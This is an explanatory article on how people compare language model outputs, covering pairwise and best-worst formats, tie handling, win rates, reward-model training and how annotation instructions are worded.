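# Judging model outputs by human comparison: best-and-worst choices, presentation order, instructions and pay

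## What human comparison of model outputs is, and what it is used for

Human comparison of model outputs is a method for evaluating language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to a question. People read two or more answers to the same question and say which one has more of some property, such as helpfulness or manipulativeness. AI developers use the results to learn which of two models is better, to check whether an automatic judge decides as people would, and to train new models. Psychologists worked out the mathematics of the method in the 1920s, when people used it to compare lifted weights and handwriting samples.

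### The basic task

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My landlord wants to raise my rent by 15 percent. Should I move out?" Two models answer. Response A sets out what a move would cost, mentions that some cities cap rent increases, and asks when the lease ends. Response B tells the user to leave at once, because landlords like this never stop and only a fool would stay. Someone with no stake in either model reads both responses, decides which is more helpful, and picks A. A study repeats this task many times with different questions, usually with many different people.

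A *response* is a model's answer to a user question. An *annotator* is a person whom researchers pay or ask to judge responses. The *construct* is the property the annotator judges, here helpfulness, which nobody can observe directly. In a *pairwise comparison*, the annotator sees two responses and chooses the one with more of the construct. Under the guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), each annotator works through a spreadsheet of 450 rows, each with a user question, a Response A and a Response B. The researchers hide which model wrote each response and randomly assign the labels A and B in every row, so "A" does not refer to the same model throughout.

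The annotator might also see a Response C, which says only that it depends on the circumstances. Choosing the most helpful and the least helpful of the three is a *best-worst choice*, and the group of responses on the screen is a *set*. If she picks A as most helpful and C as least, B must lie between them, so her two choices give three pairwise results: A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. Pairwise results that follow without a separate question for each are *implied pairs*, and the order they form is an *implicit ranking*. With four responses, two choices settle five of the six pairs, as Mohammad and Kiritchenko point out in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*. The two responses in the middle stay unordered.

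The quality that annotators are asked to judge affects the result as much as the layout does, even when the texts stay the same. If asked which of the three responses is the most *manipulative*, most annotators would presumably pick B, but they might well split over whether A or C is the least.

Two other formats are common. A *rating* is a score that an annotator gives a single response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A *ranking* puts all the responses in a set in order. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked three long research reports by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals.

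Annotators can also declare a *tie*, which means they judge that two responses have the construct in equal measure. How often they do so depends heavily on what they are judging. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a collection of human preferences in seven languages for testing automatic judges, annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of comparisons on safety but in only 13.8% of comparisons on overall quality. For naturalness, the share ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups of annotators used the tie option, rather than from the responses.

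Annotators disagree, so studies report how much. *Raw agreement* is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. *Chance-corrected agreement* is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how often annotators chose each answer overall. Its best-known measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

### Three uses and what each needs

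The most familiar use is to compare models. A model's *win rate* is, roughly, the share of comparisons it wins against a rival. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used win rates to evaluate InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences. They compared each of their models with the same baseline, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. Annotators also preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the older GPT-3 in 85% (± 3 points) of direct comparisons.

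A win rate averages many judgements, so some can be careless or eccentric without changing the winner, as long as annotators are equally likely to err in either direction. These errors still shrink the gap between the models. If annotators press the wrong button one time in five, a model that deserves to win 80% of comparisons will win 68%, and collecting more judgements of the same quality will not correct the difference. Errors that favour one model are worse, because they can change the winner. A *position effect*, the tendency to choose a response because of where it appears on the page, causes such errors if one model always appears first.

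The second use is to validate an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. Human comparison is slow. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three reports. Developers therefore leave most of the judging to a model and collect a smaller number of human judgements to check it against. The AI company Cohere did this for safety in the technical report on its model, *Command A* (2025). A jury of language models picked the safer of two responses, and its picks matched those of human annotators in 77.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Such checks can be small. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three non-expert annotators and four model judges compare the same 150 pairs, and presented the result only as additional evidence.

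When a judge is scored against human labels, those labels have to be reliable, because the judge loses a point for a correct answer if the label is wrong. Researchers therefore often collect several judgements of the same pair and take the majority. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) did this with three annotators for each pair of interfaces, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.525.

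Hwang and colleagues' results show how hard this is with long texts. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, to measure how well an automatic score matched experts' preferences. The correlation was 0.25 question by question, and 0.40 or more after they averaged the results for each of the six systems in the study. Both figures rose when they kept only the cases on which the experts agreed. The automatic score agreed with the human preferences 51.6% of the time, close to the 55.0% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are best suited to comparing whole systems. They think anyone who wants to know whether a judge measures a particular property should have annotators judge that property explicitly.

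The third use is to train a *reward model*, a model that learns to predict which response people will prefer. It reads a question and a response and returns a single number. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that get high numbers. For InstructGPT, the reward model learned from pairs in which y<sub>w</sub> was the response that the annotator preferred and y<sub>l</sub> the other one. For a question x, the loss on one pair (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

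loss = −log σ( r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>) )

Here r is the reward model's number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 50%, meaning that people are predicted to be equally likely to prefer either response. A difference of 1 gives about 73%. Training raises the preferred response's number relative to the other's.

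Training a reward model requires many pairs of responses. Ouyang and colleagues had 33,000 training prompts and asked an annotator to rank between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent evidence, because they all come from one person's reading of one set of responses. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, meaning that it fitted its training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

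Individual labels used to train reward models can be fairly noisy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and in a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell only to 69.6% for annotators whose choices were not used in training. Cohere went further in trading quality for quantity, training its reward model first on about 4 million samples that it designated as lower quality, with labels from other reward models, and then on about 350,000 better ones. In the second stage, Cohere gave reliably tied pairs a target of 0.5 so that the model could learn from ties too.

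### From handwriting to chatbots

The idea behind the reward model's formula, that a difference in score corresponds to a probability of being preferred, goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. The paper described how to turn judgments of "this one is better" into distances on a scale. The researcher must first specify what the observer should judge, which can be weight, excellence or anything else a specimen can have more or less of. The observer then compares the specimens in pairs many times, and may not answer "equal".

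People are inconsistent when they do this, and Thurstone built the scale out of the inconsistency. If an observer prefers specimen 1 to specimen 2 almost every time, the two must lie far apart. If she prefers it about half the time, they lie close together. In the simplest version of the law, her impressions of every specimen fluctuate by the same amount, and the distance is:

S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub> = √2 × x<sub>12</sub>

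S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> are the positions of the two specimens, and the unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuation. The term x<sub>12</sub> is the number of standard deviations that a table of the normal curve gives for the proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1. If that proportion is 76%, x<sub>12</sub> is about 0.71 and the specimens lie one unit apart.

Thurstone stated the law for one observer who judges the same pair again and again. Model evaluations nearly always use a group of people who each judge a pair once. Thurstone thought using a group was acceptable for practical purposes, as long as it did not divide into camps that liked or disliked certain features of a specimen on principle. Such a division is a real worry for a construct like manipulation. If half the annotators consider an emotional appeal manipulative and the other half consider it kind, the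 average doesn't represent either half's view.

Comparing every item with every other takes a lot of work, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Around 1990, Jordan Louviere and colleagues developed best-worst scaling, which gets more comparisons out of each question. Mohammad and Kiritchenko trace its roots to work by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce in the 1960s. In their tests, best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores than ratings.

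Language model developers started using larger sets for a similar reason. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier trained reward models for summarising text on comparisons between two outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine outputs at a time to collect comparisons faster. The annotators ranked all the outputs instead of choosing only the best and worst, but this saves effort in the same way, because a person reads each response once and the researchers get several pairs.

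### A recent protocol: Command A

Most evaluations of finished models still compare two responses at a time. For its evaluations, Cohere had annotators write most of the prompts, then cut the collection to about 800: 350 general ones, 150 that need reasoning and 300 about code. It preferred a fixed set to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, because a new model there often needs several thousand votes before its score is reliable, and because users' prompts tend towards simpler topics.

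For each prompt, an annotator sees two responses in random order. She first scores each one from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and may mark common kinds of failure. Then she states a preference on a five-point scale: A is much better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, B is much better. About 65 annotators contribute to a full run. The separate scores record how good each response is, which the preference cannot show because an annotator may prefer one of two bad responses.

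To calculate the win rate, Cohere merges "much better" and "slightly better" and counts each tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Merging the two strengths apparently loses little, since Cohere found that using the full five-point scale did not change the order of the models, though it helped annotators feel confident in their answers. On the general prompts, Command A scored 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first score is a clear win, but the second is a draw, because with 350 prompts and one independent verdict on each, chance alone could move the figure by about 5 points in either direction.

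Some papers treat ties differently. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had annotators choose which of two responses better demonstrated a set of stated values. It leaves ties out of the win rate and reports them separately. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) gives both a strict win rate, which counts only outright wins, and a weighted one, which gives partial credit for ties. The choice can change the result a lot when ties are common. For example, if 100 comparisons on safety produce 95 ties (close to the tie rate in *PRIMEAPE*), 4 wins and 1 loss, Cohere's formula gives a win rate of 51.5%. Leaving out the ties gives 80%, and counting outright wins as a share of all comparisons gives 4%. A win rate is therefore very hard to interpret without the tie rule and the number of ties.

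The weighted rate in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* counts a comparison as a tie if annotators choose opposite sides. So a tie can mean that annotators saw no difference, or that they saw a clear difference but disagreed about which output it favored.

### The order of decisions

Researchers first decide what the comparison will be used for, because that determines whether to spend money on more questions, more annotators per question or more pairs. They next decide what quality to measure and how to word the question put to annotators. They then choose whether to use pairs, best-worst sets or ratings, how many responses to show, and whether to allow ties.

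The next step is to write the instructions, and it isn't obvious how detailed they should be. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) asked people to compare how closely pairs of sentences were related in meaning. They could write detailed rules for every kind of case, which risked oversimplifying the concept, or they could give a short description and a few examples and rely on intuition. They chose to rely on intuition, partly to find out whether people's intuitions agreed.

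The researchers then decide how to randomise the order of the responses, whom to recruit and what to pay, and how to turn choices into a ranking and measure agreement. It makes sense to settle the ranking method and the agreement measure before collecting any data, because a team that has already seen its results can pick whichever tie rule makes its model look best. A win rate can be recalculated later under a different rule, but the team can't recover ties that it never let annotators record, or find out which response came first if nobody saved the order.

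## Choosing between pairs, best-and-worst sets and ratings

After deciding what to measure, researchers have to choose how annotators will judge the responses. For example, to measure manipulativeness in the three answers about the rent increase, an annotator could rate each answer, compare two of them, make a best-worst choice among all three, or rank them. The table compares these formats, using sets of four for best-worst choices and ranking.

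| Format | Responses to read per question | Pairwise results per question | What happens if two responses are equal | Shows how much of the construct a response has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 | 0 | Same score | Yes |
| Pair | 2 | 1 | A tie, or a guess if there is no tie option | No |
| Best-worst set of four | 4 | 5 | Usually a guess | No |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 6 | A shared rank, or a guess | No |

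The last column matters most, because in a best-worst question annotators have to pick one answer as the most manipulative even if all three are harmless. Three ratings of 1 would show that nothing was wrong. But ratings are only useful if annotators use the scale in roughly the same way, and they often don't.

### What goes wrong with ratings

Ratings are nonetheless popular. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, which have a few fixed points, such as 1 to 5.

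Annotators differ in how strict they are and in how much of the scale they use. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, because the experts worked in three groups that each rated a different category.

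Strictness alone does little harm if every annotator rates every model, since a strict annotator is then strict with all of them, but it does more harm if different people rate different models. Even when everyone rates every model, an annotator who uses the whole scale has more influence on the average than one who gives only 3s and 4s.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging ratings can reverse a person's real preference. Suppose an annotator values two stories from model X at 3.0 each and two stories from model Y at 2.1 and 3.1, and rates each story by rounding its value up to a whole number. She prefers X's stories, which she values at 3.0 on average, compared with 2.6 for Y's. But she gives X two 3s and Y a 3 and a 4, so Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3. Rounding left X's average unchanged and raised Y's by 0.9, more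 than X's real lead of 0.4.

Rounding up adds less than one point, so it can reverse the ranking of two models only if they are within a point of each other. That is common, because new models are often small improvements on old ones. Still, over hundreds of varied responses, rounding should add about half a point to both models' average ratings. The ranking could reverse only if one model's responses were just above a scale point much more often than the other's, which seems unusual.

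Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings in practice, on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They predicted that annotators would prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, and made two more predictions about how the models would compare with human writers. Average scores on a five-point scale confirmed only two of the five predictions. All five held under their own method, in which annotators read stories from two sources and estimate how likely they would be to prefer one source to the other. The test depends on the predictions being right, but there is no obvious reason why readers would not prefer much larger models.

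They don't think pairwise comparison solves the problem either. A chatbot could give slightly better advice than its rival in 90 conversations and dangerous advice in the other 10. It would win 90% of the comparisons, but most people would rightly refuse to use it.

### The case for best-worst choices

The main evidence favoring best-worst choices over ratings is a 2017 experiment reported in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half were single words and the rest short phrases, such as "nothing wrong".

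Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For the best-worst choices, the researchers made 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term appearing in eight sets. Ten workers then picked the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Each method therefore used 64,140 answers, or 20 per term.

Nobody knows the true positivity of "nothing wrong", so Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not check which method was more accurate. They checked instead whether a method would give the same result if someone repeated it. Their measure, *split-half reliability*, works like this:

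1. Split the answers at random into two halves.
2. Calculate a score for every term from each half separately.
3. Rank the terms by each set of scores and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
4. Repeat with new random splits (100 in this experiment) and take the average.

Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The difference is statistically significant but small, and with this many answers either method would do. The difference was much larger on the 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, where best-worst choices scored 0.79 and ratings 0.17. When workers rated the same term twice, they gave a different score 37% of the time.

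Scores can have high split-half reliability and still be wrong. If most annotators mistake bluntness for manipulation, both halves will contain the same mistake and will correlate highly.

In the result people usually cite, best-worst choices reached a split-half reliability of 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten. That is a 70% reduction in answers, but not in reading, because each best-worst answer requires reading four terms and each rating requires reading one. Three best-worst answers per term come to twelve readings per term, compared with ten for the ratings. This hardly matters with single words, because reading a word takes almost no time. With 300-word responses, reading is most of the work, and the advantage of best-worst choices would disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure the effort each kind of question takes.

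The experiment is good evidence that best-worst choices work well on words and short phrases, but it gives little evidence about the cost of using them on chatbot answers. The large gap on awkward phrases suggests that comparing items could help more as they get harder to judge.

### Results on longer and harder material

The closest evidence on long model outputs comes from a legal study, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a model wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either compared two documents or scored one against a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. Rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from the rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric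 scoring.

This is a big difference, but a rubric isn't the same as an overall rating. The rubrics gave credit only for what their writers had thought of in advance, and the prompts that created the three levels may have changed other things too. A lawyer who gave each document an overall score from 1 to 5 might have done much better.

Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings is a cleaner test of ratings because the same experts rated and compared the same 150 paintings. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When the researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs, the chance-corrected agreement was 0.306, against 0.373 for the direct comparisons. The experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when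 they compared them, which may explain part of the gap.

The comparisons produced better agreement but took about 108 expert-hours in total, while the ratings took about 7, mainly because each group had to judge 612 pairs but only 50 paintings. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts in the group. For ratings, the correlation was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. Three experts could rate their paintings in a combined hour and a half or so, while one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons. These correlations are not strictly comparable, because each format was measured against its own five-expert ranking. But a team with a fixed budget should at least consider hiring more raters before it switches to pairs.

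Best-worst choices have done less well outside word lists. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) tested several formats on replies from dialogue systems. Continuous scales, on which annotators can give any value instead of one of a few points, produced more consistent ratings than Likert scales or best-worst choices.

Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, tried best-worst choices on implicit bias. Like manipulation, implicit bias is subtle and subjective. Four trained linguists read messages in which employees praised a colleague, and looked for sentences like "You're a great engineer for a woman!" They first labelled each sentence with a type of bias or none, then made best-worst choices among the 107 sentences that had raised suspicion. Labelling took about 45 minutes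 per person, and the best-worst choices took about 3.5 hours.

The extra time added fairly little information to what the quicker labels already contained. The share of linguists who had labelled a sentence as biased had a correlation of 0.72 with its best-worst score. This was a small study by a company that needed something practical for its own data, and the linguists reported their own times for the best-worst task. But two of the study's objections don't depend on its numbers.

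Best-worst choices waste effort when the quality being measured is rare. In a collection of 4,224 sentences, Glenn and colleagues found bias in only 452. At that rate, about 64% of random sets of four contain no biased sentence, so annotators who have to choose the most biased one are guessing. The scores also have meaning only relative to the other items in the study, so a new model's responses can't be added to the old scale until someone compares them with the old responses.

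*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much work best-worst choices take for thousands of items. It introduces an iterated version that sorts items into top, middle and bottom groups, then sorts each group again, producing 27 ordered groups after three rounds. This method ranked product reviews well, but people have to reread every item in each round. A simple slider gave similar results for less work. When ten people rated each of 100 reviews with a slider, their average ratings correlated at 0.881 with the reviewers' star ratings.

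Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably use direct ratings. I would limit that conclusion to large collections of fairly easy items. Someone comparing three answers to the same question doesn't need to rank thousands of items, so they don't need repeated rounds. The slider also worked much less well on replies in a conversation, where the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3.

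### Reading time and the size of a set

Larger sets give more pairwise results per response read, but annotators need longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people who saw a set of words and either picked the most positive one or ranked them all. After picking a word, people also labelled it as positive or negative. After ranking a set, they marked the point that separated the positive words from the negative ones. For a set of k words, the average times in seconds were roughly:

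picking one word = 4.01 + 0.63k

ranking all words = −0.32 + 4.41k

With four words, picking one takes about 6.5 seconds and ranking all four takes about 17.3. A best-worst question needs two picks, so it should take at most about 13 seconds, or 2.6 seconds for each of the five pairwise results it gives. A ranking gives six pairwise results at 2.9 seconds each, so the time per result is nearly the same.

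Each extra word in a set adds only 0.63 seconds to a pick because people read a word almost instantly. But a 300-word response takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed, and annotators may have to go back to the first response by the time they finish the fourth. The best set size also depends on these timings. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculated from the times they measured that ranking ten words gives the most information per second. Under a different assumption about how response times grow, the best question was a choice between two words.

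For longer texts, the most useful measurements come from translation. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators scored one to four translations of the same text side by side. The time per translation fell when they saw two instead of one, but did not fall further with three or four. Three gave the best combination of speed and consistency. When asked how many they could handle at once, six annotators answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

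Comparing isn't always faster than rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about as long to compare image captions as to rate them, probably because reading the captions took much of the time.

Once annotators have read the responses, though, further questions take little extra time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds (9% more) when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. This is a good reason to combine formats, as Cohere did when it collected a score for each response along with a preference.

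### Whether to allow ties

If the form has no tie option, an annotator who sees no difference between two responses has to guess. The argument for forcing a guess is that people often notice more than they are sure of. If 100 annotators can barely tell two responses apart, they might split 55 to 45, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If they could declare a tie, most of them would, and that evidence would be lost.

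*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated the effect of offering a "no preference" option. The simulated observers chose it whenever a difference fell below a threshold, and each such answer counted as half a vote for each side. Over 10,000 runs, the option narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences too small.

Annotators also differ in how readily they declare a tie. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Model judges can also overuse ties. In *GenArena* (2026), a judge that could declare a tie did so in nearly 40% of the cases where people had picked a clear winner.

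Coarse rating scales also create unintended ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave a model judge 7,000 pairs of responses. The judge gave equal scores to 59.8% of pairs when it scored the responses separately, but called only 3.9% ties when it compared them directly. Its scores fell into 20 levels. A five-point scale leaves even less room to separate similar responses, though people may use it differently from a model judge.

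The argument for allowing ties is that many of them are real. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training models with tied preferences, reports that 29.4% of the comparisons in a dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations are ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena users declare ties more often when two models are closely matched, as one would expect if the ties are real. Discarding these ties makes the models look further apart than they are.

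Forced guesses also need many annotators to cancel out. If only one person judges each pair, her guess looks the same as a confident choice. Nearly all the safety comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* ended in a tie, so if annotators had been forced to choose, almost all of their answers would have been guesses.

A plain tie doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad. Annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, could mark a tie as "Both good" or "Both bad", but were told to use ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". For manipulation, the equivalent options would be "both are manipulative" and "neither is manipulative". Researchers need that distinction if they want to know how often a model manipulates people, because a win rate doesn't show this.

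### A rule for choosing

Ratings or yes-or-no labels are the right choice for finding out how much of a construct responses have, or whether they have it at all. Annotators should get examples of what the points on the scale mean, and the same people should rate every model. If the construct is rare, it is better to label every response first and compare only those that at least one annotator flagged.

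If the aim is to find out which response has more of the construct, use comparisons, and let the number and length of the responses decide the format:

- For two models, or for responses that run to several pages, use pairs.
- For three or more models with answers of a few paragraphs, use best-worst sets of three. The two choices already give the full order, so there is no reason to ask for a ranking.
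- For words, phrases or single sentences, use best-worst sets of four.
- Ask for a full ranking of four or more only if the order of the middle responses matters.

The lengths are a judgement based on the timings above, which are mostly for words and translations, so it is worth timing a few annotators on real responses before choosing the set size.

A tie option is suitable if only a few people judge each question or if the responses may well be equal, while a forced choice is better if many people judge each question and small differences matter. In a best-worst study of manipulation, a simple alternative to a tie option is to ask annotators, after their two choices, whether the response they picked as most manipulative is manipulative at all.

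## Writing instructions for a concept that people read differently

Two annotators can read the same responses with equal care and still judge them by different criteria. If asked which response is more manipulative, one might look for flattery and false urgency, while the other picks whichever sounds more insistent. This problem affects pairwise comparisons, best-worst sets and ratings. Researchers can give everyone the same definition, or they can accept that people differ and measure the differences, but they need to decide which before they write the instructions.

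### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. With *prescriptive* instructions, annotators apply the researchers' definition even if they disagree with it. With *descriptive* instructions, they report their own view, and the results are like a very detailed opinion survey. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while someone studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

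To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
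| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had a definition and a question about criteria, yet its workers agreed with one another no more than the workers who gave personal opinions. Disagreements within the two groups also tended to be about the same posts, which suggests that workers in the control group fell back on their own views. So a short definition may not be enough to make an instruction prescriptive in practice.

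The size of the effect probably depends on the posts. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was more disagreement to remove than usual. The control group's prompt also lacked the request to disregard personal feelings, so the detailed guidelines may not account for the whole effect.

### What each choice makes a label mean

Suppose an annotator says that Response B is more manipulative than Response A. Under prescriptive instructions, this means she thinks B fits the researchers' definition better, and they can correct her if she is wrong. Under descriptive instructions, it means she finds B more manipulative. She might have misread the text or clicked the wrong button, but the researchers can't overrule her just because they disagree.

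The type of instruction affects how researchers should combine answers. If seven of ten annotators pick B under a prescriptive instruction, the other three probably made mistakes or found a gap in the guidelines, and a majority vote is reasonable. Under a descriptive instruction, the seven-to-three split is the result, and reporting only that B won would hide the minority's view.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes a finer distinction between three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers use human judgements to train a model.

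- As an *extension* of the developers, annotators answer as the developers would. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?"
- As *evidence*, annotators help to establish a fact, which can be a fact about public opinion. The developers might ask whether most people would find a response offensive.
- As an *authority*, annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the model behaves. The developers might ask whether the system should be able to produce a response at all.

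Prescriptive instructions fit the first role, while descriptive ones fit the third and the part of the second that concerns public opinion. The roles also call for different people. Developers should ask doctors whether a medical claim is true, but they need a representative sample to learn what the public finds offensive.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* is a clear prescriptive case. Its seven experts judged responses against principles drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. The stated aim was to apply that framework, not to represent the range of opinion among Muslims, so the experts' preferences show which responses they thought fit the framework better and don't measure what Muslims in general prefer.

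Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and abuse, and could not clearly place two of them. One of those two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but for one criterion, annotators still had to decide which hashtags were "problematic". If a dataset's creators haven't chosen an approach, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between annotators reflects a mistake or a difference of opinion.

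### The question and the definition

The question that opens an instruction should name one construct and make clear whose point of view counts. "Which response is more manipulative?" leaves open whether annotators should judge the intent behind a response or its effect on the user. A descriptive version might be "Which response would you feel more manipulated by, if you had asked this question?"

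There is little direct evidence on how the wording of instructions changes comparisons of written answers. In the closest experiment, from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short drives in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. A person can favour the drive that earned more points or the one with better decisions, and these are sometimes different drives.

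When the researchers changed only the question in one test, people's choices moved towards the intended criterion, but the effect was statistically significant only for some criteria in some settings. Training people to use a criterion worked much better, although in a follow-up it failed for one criterion when people applied it in a new domain, possibly because they were tired. Rewording a question is easy and worth trying, but it probably won't replace training when the criterion is unfamiliar.

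Background information can also affect people's choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that changing what participants believed about a self-driving car's abilities changed which driving videos they preferred. Telling annotators that responses come from "an early experimental model" could plausibly have a similar effect. In the same paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will train a system. Researchers who want honest reactions should therefore describe the study's purpose carefully.

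The definition comes next. In a descriptive study, it should only make clear which everyday sense of the word the researchers mean, but in a prescriptive study, annotators need to be able to apply it to cases that its writer never saw.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much precise instructions help. Crowd workers marked the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, with three workers per text. Some instructions were vague and asked for words that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. A precise instruction defined a word as important if removing it would make the worker less confident in the answer.

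Workers rating the film reviews agreed with each other most when they had the precise instruction. Most of the patterns from the reviews did not hold for the common-sense questions, where workers agreed fairly well anyway. Chiang and Lee had chosen these workers because they had worked carefully on earlier tasks, so vague wording was a problem even for conscientious people. It seems sensible to put more effort into the definition when a pilot shows that people disagree without one.

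More detailed instructions aren't always better. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared detailed and coarse instructions for judging long answers to medical questions. When given to a model judge, the detailed instructions could improve its agreement with experts on whether an answer was correct, while the coarse ones worked better for relevance. The test measured a model's agreement with people, so it doesn't show how two human annotators would respond. A similar pattern in people is plausible, though, because rules for correctness are easier to write than rules for relevance.

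### Covered behaviours, examples and borderline cases

A definition of manipulation is abstract, so researchers often add a list of manipulative behaviours, such as inducing guilt or inventing a deadline. Annotators need to know whether the list is complete. Otherwise, some will stick to it while others add behaviours of their own. The list can also lead annotators to count behaviours, so that they judge a response with three mild compliments more manipulative than one with a single serious threat.

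A descriptive study should have a shorter list of criteria or none. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) shows how to adapt one set of criteria to both approaches. It recommends prescriptive guidelines for a content moderation system and suggests a loose definition with only three of the criteria for a descriptive study.

Examples make a definition easier to understand, but people also copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that crowd workers had written to test language models. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a simple word pattern, such as starting with "How long". Workers used the same patterns in 60.5% of the items they wrote.

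Some of that overlap could come from the task itself, because a question about duration naturally starts with "How long". To check this, Parmar and colleagues had ten participants write questions with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. In another task, adding examples raised the share for "What is the name" from 8% to 32%. The survey was small, but the increases are large, and the 38% gives an idea of how much of the pattern occurs without examples.

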